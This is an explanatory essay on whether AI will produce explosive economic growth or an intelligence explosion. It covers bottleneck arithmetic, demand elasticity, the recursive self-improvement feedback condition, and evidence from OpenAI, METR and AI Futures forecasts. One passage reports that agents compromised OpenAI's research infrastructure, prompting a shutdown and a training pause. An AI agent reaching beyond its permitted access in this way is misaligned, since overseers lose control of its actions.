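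Let f be the share of all working time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that work becomes. Producing the old level of output then takes 1 − f + f/k of the old working time. If people who are no longer needed for the faster work move to the rest, output rises by the factor

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If half of all work becomes ten times faster, the same output takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, so output rises 1.82-fold. Over 15 years, that is 4.1% a year. If only a fifth of work becomes ten times faster, output rises 1.22-fold, or 1.3% a year over the same period.

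| Share of work that speeds up | Speed-up | Rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 15 years | Yearly growth if it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Without limit | 1.02-fold | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | Tenfold | 1.22-fold | 1.3% | 5% |
| 50% | Tenfold | 1.82-fold | 4.1% | 16% |
| 50% | Without limit | 2-fold | 4.7% | 19% |
| 90% | Tenfold | 5.3-fold | 11.7% | 51% |
| 100% | Tenfold | 10-fold | 16.6% | 78% |

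These rates leave out growth from other sources. The 2% row matches an example in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an article by the economist Charles Jones. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so even free and unlimited software would not make everything else abundant.

Reaching 10% growth a year for 15 years from this source alone would require a tenfold speed-up in about 85% of all work, which is very demanding in an economy with many physical jobs. The calculation assumes that every freed worker finds useful work in the slower half. If none of them could, output would not rise.

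However, bottlenecks limit how much output rises, not how quickly. The 1.82-fold rise gives modest growth if it is spread over 15 years, but 16% a year if it happens in four, which is enough for MacAskill to win his bet. In this calculation, slow adoption keeps the growth rate down, so the evidence on adoption does bear on whether growth will explode soon. But a four-year burst would end once AI had sped up all the work it could, and would not be a growth singularity.

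Bottlenecks can hold back growth for much longer in a full model. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti simulate a model in which automation also helps to produce new ideas. One run assumes that AI continues historical patterns in private business. The other treats AI as a break with the past and is based on the computer sector, where automation has been fast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their headline figures, which are that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

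### Five assumptions behind explosive growth

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. It can occur in a version of the Solow model, the standard textbook model of how investment raises output, because when machines replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. But they argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice.

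One assumption is that automation will be fast and reach the whole economy. Firms' slow reorganisation counts against this. The best response is that automation may need to reach much less of the economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) describes a simulation, GATE, in which growth exceeded 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% required 50% to 70%. Even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, removing all the labour from 30% of work would raise output by 43%, or almost 20% a year if it took two years. This response weakens the requirement that automation reach the whole economy, but the automation would still have to be very fast.

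Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) find something similar in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas cite the paper to support their own view, since only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. The scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the extreme one would require firms to deepen their use of AI enormously within four years.

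Explosive growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Otherwise the automated part of the economy grows while its share of spending shrinks, and growth comes to depend on what AI can't produce. Moll and Imas's examples are messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because of who provides them, such as care from a familiar nurse. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and that this eventually stops mattering. If AI can do the messy jobs too, they no longer limit growth. This argument is persuasive for messy jobs but much less so for land, or for patients who want a human nurse.

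Someone must also buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. If AI replaced many workers, they would have less to spend, but the income from the output would still go to someone, who could spend it, invest it in more machines or pay it in taxes that governments pass on to others. The greater risk is probably that firms delay investing while they wait for better equipment.

The assumption about cyberattacks, that AI-driven incidents won't destroy economic value, seems the easiest of Moll and Imas's assumptions to satisfy. Even if attacks destroyed 5% of output every year, output would be 5% lower, but after the first year it would grow just as fast as without them. To keep slowing growth, attacks would have to destroy a larger share of output each year. They could do more harm indirectly, by making firms afraid to connect AI to their systems.

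The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and development so thoroughly that technology improves explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe three drivers of explosive growth, and only one, increasing returns to scale, resembles this assumption. The other two are a rapidly expanding AI workforce and a large rise in output from automation within a short period. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, growth could reach double digits for a while even if AI did little for research.

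This is also the best response to Moll and Imas as a whole. If five independent assumptions each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 17%. But the assumptions are not independent, since an AI good enough to run a research programme could probably handle many messy jobs. Some of the assumptions may also be unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. They concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed up growth tenfold, but this leaves open when such AI will exist and how soon firms will use it.

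More argument may not settle this question. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagreed widely even when they had incentives to find common ground. It suggests that they start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI.

### Quiggin on falling prices and demand

The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks the outcome depends on how demand responds to falling prices. In October, he responded to a discussion of Moll and Imas's article with *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. In the subtitle, he jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away.

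In the original version, *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) observes that if computers double in speed every two years, they become about a thousand times faster in twenty. People might then use them for mostly the same things as before. Computing would become almost free and eventually stop contributing to growth, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had in photography and music, and each activity would then improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example is communication, which went digital around 1990, when its rate of technical progress rose from 4% or 5% a year to 70%.

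The elasticity of demand for computation determines which of these happens. If a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by more than 1%, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes a growing share of spending as its price falls. If the quantity rises by less than 1%, the share shrinks. The economy stays on its familiar path only if the elasticity is very close to one, a case Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

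The same idea extends the bottleneck arithmetic. Let σ (sigma) measure how readily people switch towards whatever has become cheaper, with σ = 0 for fixed proportions. The rise in output is then

(1 − f + f × k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

or simply k^f when σ is exactly one. If half of all work becomes ten times faster, the results are:

| σ | Rise in output | Yearly growth over 15 years | Share of spending on the faster half afterwards |
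|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82-fold | 4.1% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 1.98-fold | 4.7% | 14% |
| 1 | 3.16-fold | 8.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5-fold | 12.0% | 91% |

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* attributes the value of 0.2 to Jones. With the same AI and the same amount of automation, growth is modest when σ is 0.2 and reaches double digits when σ is 2. The table therefore shows why Moll and Imas need their assumption about spending.

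In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above one. He suggested that it might stay near one because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. In a new introduction in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the question to AI and found it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. Most of the money invested in giant data centres would then be lost. His argument is less confident than his October title. He added that no one can tell for sure, and in 2005 he had refused to rule out that information technology would spread through large parts of the economy.

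Recent spending doesn't settle the question either. AI companies' revenues have risen sharply while the price of a given level of performance has plummeted, which suggests an elasticity above one. But part of the increase came from new customers and better models rather than lower prices, and Quiggin links to a chart that shows spending on tokens levelling off. The elasticity can also change. Unlike a calculator, AI can take on new kinds of work as it improves, so decades of data on computing may be a poor guide to demand for AI.

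### If AI can do the remaining work

The bottleneck arithmetic applies only if some work stays slow. If AI and robots could do all work, no human task would limit output, and growth would depend on how fast the economy could build more machines.

Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output, each dollar of equipment produces a dollars of output a year, and a share d of the equipment wears out each year. Output then grows at the rate

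s × a − d

If s is a quarter, d is 5% and three dollars of equipment produce one dollar of output a year, growth is only 3.3%. It reaches 10% when each dollar of equipment produces 60 cents a year, and 20% when it produces a full dollar. So even complete automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. The machines also have to be cheap for what they produce and quick to build.

If *a* stays constant, growth is steady, however fast it is. A growth singularity requires *a* to keep rising at an increasing rate, which again assumes that AI transforms research. The singularity also requires materials, energy and physical space. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) urges people who discuss AI's future to think harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. SpaceX's goal of Kardashev Type II status would require one.

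Slow adoption in 2026 is weak evidence about this scenario, because firms can't yet buy the machines it involves. But slow adoption does suggest that firms would need time to buy, install and learn to trust these machines after they were invented.

### If new firms displace old ones

Step 2 of the argument assumes that existing firms have to change. They might instead lose their customers to new firms that use AI for nearly everything and have no old procedures to replace.

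AI-run firms can displace established firms quickly once they start. Suppose they have 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles each year. They would have half the market in less than seven years, even if no established firm changed. Slow firms are also less of a bottleneck for an industry than slow tasks are for a firm, because a policy from a fast insurer can replace one from a slow insurer, but every task needed to produce a policy has to get done.

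A new firm would still have to meet the industry's other requirements. An insurer needs a licence, financial reserves and customers who trust it to pay. A hospital needs a building and nurses, and an electricity company needs a grid. New firms are therefore most likely to displace existing ones in businesses where most of the work is digital and little official permission is needed, such as translation, advertising and some kinds of software. A growth singularity would also require them to do so in farming, construction and transport, where a new firm has to acquire land or equipment before it can replace an existing one.

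The threat from competitors that adopt AI sooner could by itself speed up adoption, because firms would lose more by waiting for better AI. Past delays mostly occurred at firms whose competitors were equally slow, so they would overstate future delays in an industry facing this threat.

Surveys that count each firm once would detect displacement late, because an AI-run firm could take half of an industry's sales and still count as one adopter.

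## What does direct evidence from AI research say about how near it is?

The best evidence about an intelligence explosion comes from AI research rather than surveys of firms. AI now does much of the routine research at the leading companies, and it is probably making their models improve faster. But nobody has shown that this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips and people.

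### Why some researchers doubt an explosion

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil's forecasts by describing a "complexity brake". Progress slows as scientists study a natural system more deeply, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves believed that the software for a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that brain science advances in irregular, unpredictable steps.

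The premise about cognition now looks wrong, at least for AI far beyond anything that existed in 2011. Developers built systems that prove theorems and write software without working out how the brain reasons. They did it by training large networks on text and then on problems with checkable answers. The complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself if each advance takes more effort than the last.

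The computer scientist Toby Walsh collected further objections in a 2017 article, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He argued that speed alone is not intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster still wouldn't play chess. He also distinguished doing a task well from being able to get better at it. Finally, the gains from self-improvement may shrink. If the first round adds 50% of a machine's original intelligence, the next adds 25%, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the machine can improve forever without reaching twice its original level.

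AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which weakens Walsh's distinction between ability at a task and ability to improve. His point about shrinking gains still holds, but they prevent an intelligence explosion only if they shrink fast enough.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against the strong claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this claim needs very strong evidence, because growth that speeds up for a while often flattens later. For example, a 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

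Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, so later discoveries take more effort. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up that pace took far more labour and money.

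*Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's paper, also covers his points about bottlenecks and physical limits. If AI progress needs better search, computation and storage, it can go only as fast as the slowest of them improves. Hardware gains may not produce equal gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

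These are good reasons not to assume an explosion, but falling research productivity doesn't rule one out. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Better chips did little of that extra research, so companies had to hire more engineers. AI can do some of the extra research needed to improve AI, and the dispute is about whether it can do enough to cause an explosion.

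### The feedback condition

Each gain in AI adds research effort, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, so the next gain requires more effort. Progress accelerates on its own only if each gain adds more research effort than the next gain requires.

Suppose a company's AI takes 12 months to double in efficiency, and the company then adds no more people or chips. In the strong case, each doubling triples the available research effort, but the next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last. In the weak case, each doubling doubles the available effort, but the next requires three times as much as the last.

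| Doubling | Strong feedback (months) | Weak feedback (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8 | 18 |
| Third | 5.3 | 27 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 60.8 |
| Total | 31.3 | 158.3 |

With strong feedback, any number of doublings takes no more than 36 months in total. The arithmetic therefore gives unlimited progress within three years, though a real company would run into some other limit first. With weak feedback, five doublings take more than 13 years. AI contributes heavily to research in both cases, so evidence that it contributes is not enough to show that an explosion is coming.

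Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition as

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here a measures how existing algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of further improvement, b how much efficiency raises a model's capability, and c how much capability raises the rate of improvement. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, c has to exceed 1.2 to meet the condition. (The left side equals 1 + φ in the equation dA/dt = A^(1+φ), so this is the same condition as a positive φ.) In industries from farming to semiconductors, a alone is well below one, which is Thorstad's point about ideas. An explosion therefore depends on the second term, bc, which hardly existed before AI could do research.

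Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how much gains in AI capability raise research productivity. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual increase had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow fourfold at 15% per point and 2.4-fold at 9%.

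By this estimate, the feedback was below the threshold in September 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues found that it was getting stronger. The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be wrong, and the researchers stress that both their data and their model are very uncertain.

The feedback depends on AI's efficiency as well as its capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. In 80% of the paper's simulated cases, efficiency was the weaker of the two. A company could therefore keep automating more kinds of research task and still not get an intelligence explosion, because running the automated researchers would take too many chips.

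### How much research agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on automated research tasks. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

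By the middle of August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures running time rather than useful output, since an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown a lot.

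Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

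Success rates varied widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

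According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken, and the analysts left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If they used the same method in November, the November figures probably leave out many tasks that are hard to check. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rates understate progress if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid what agents do badly.

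Even if agents had a high success rate, the work left to people would limit how much research sped up. If agents did 46% of research instantly, it would go only 1.9 times as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In the summer, very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

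### Choosing which experiments to run

Planning matters because a laboratory can't run every experiment its agents think of. Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the part that comes after picking a problem.

The study used eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test, called the Researcher, could only describe experiments and read reports on them. A separate agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so a model could not do better just by being a better programmer. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an AI chip.

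Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent and budget, but no AI help with choosing experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 could be only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

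Efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final scores, they found that scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The newest models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but their final results are improving no faster than in 2024. The gain in efficiency matters more if chips are the main limit on AI research, because it works like a larger supply of computing, while the steady trend in final scores is more relevant if the limit is finding ideas that the best people would miss.

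The tasks Jaffe and Sherburn chose suit AI because they give quick feedback and a program can score the results. A laboratory's most important decisions, such as which design to use for a training run that takes months, give much slower feedback and involve far more than one chip.

Models do worse at judging work that a program can't score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in the same fields in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but fell far behind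 it on concrete approaches.

Both tests score models on how well they agree with people, so a model would lose points for a brilliant idea that nobody else had. Still, a model that often can't tell which of two proposals experts would prefer is probably not ready to run a laboratory alone.

### Whether progress has already sped up

If AI is accelerating research, models should be improving faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed computing figures, staffing figures and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR tentatively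 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models matter a great deal. With only the public models, a sceptic could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace.

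The best objection comes from nostalgebraist (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The writer notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which practise solving problems through reinforcement learning. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

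Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the first half of this account. Three of the four measures it examined had sped up, and the best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its pace in 2027 should settle at about twice the old one, but if agents are the main cause, it should keep rising as they improve.

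OpenAI's data on an earlier stage of training are harder to explain this way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a perplexity of two means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so better reasoning training can't directly lower it.

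In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Another LessWrong commenter suggests an ordinary cause. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated human research and use computing power it couldn't exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter isn't certain that this explanation is right, but considers it the leading one.

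That seems fair. The date fits, and with only 13 models in more than three years, a few points determine the new slope. If a backlog is the cause, the fall in loss should slow again when OpenAI has caught up, because a backlog can be used only once. Evidence from the nine months since February can't yet distinguish a backlog from a lasting acceleration. Needing different explanations for OpenAI and Anthropic is only a minor weakness in the sceptics' case, because the two companies have different histories.

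It is also unclear how much the lower loss improves capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR research note of December 5 about why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend when two indices of capability, one of them the ECI, did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, to improve an answer. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not necessarily mean a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

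### Where chips could stop the feedback

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works out what METR's findings at Anthropic imply for the feedback condition. Davidson describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

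He concludes that AI adds much more labour than he had thought. He changed his mind much less about whether extra labour increases the total effort, because research also needs chips for experiments. A company with ten times as many agents can't run ten times as many experiments if its chips are already busy. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in pace without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless, but not against the moderate view that chips will cap progress at several times today's pace.

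Some algorithms may also work only at a large scale, in which case researchers would need larger training runs to find or use the next ones, however clever their agents were. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson thinks the new evidence makes an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but says "it could still go either way." He notes that fully automated research would make progress much faster even if the feedback were too weak to sustain an acceleration. In the weak case in the table, for example, a company that suddenly got five times as much research effort would finish every doubling in a fifth of the time, but each doubling would still take longer than the one before. The first year or two might look to outsiders much like the start of an explosion.

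### Forecasts for 2027 and the record of earlier ones

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, drew stronger conclusions than Davidson. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

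The group's main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so nostalgebraist's objection applies to the forecast too. The group's forecasting model is also sensitive to research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into it, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improving taste alone would sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive because it assumes that a trend on eight small tasks will continue and also holds for research at the leading companies.

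The condition about a deliberate slowdown matters because OpenAI has already slowed some of its own work. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to work on other models. A company can therefore slow work on one model without slowing its overall research nearly as much.

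Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

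In an earlier essay, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. METR's later estimate suggests that Todd underestimated this speedup too.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI progress will soon slow. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because Todd scored forecasts of measures such as benchmarks and revenue, which can rise quickly whether or not AI improves itself. Company leaders, unlike the other groups, had been slightly too optimistic, so OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 may take somewhat longer. People who forecast the explosion itself, such as Good in 1965, have sometimes been far too early.
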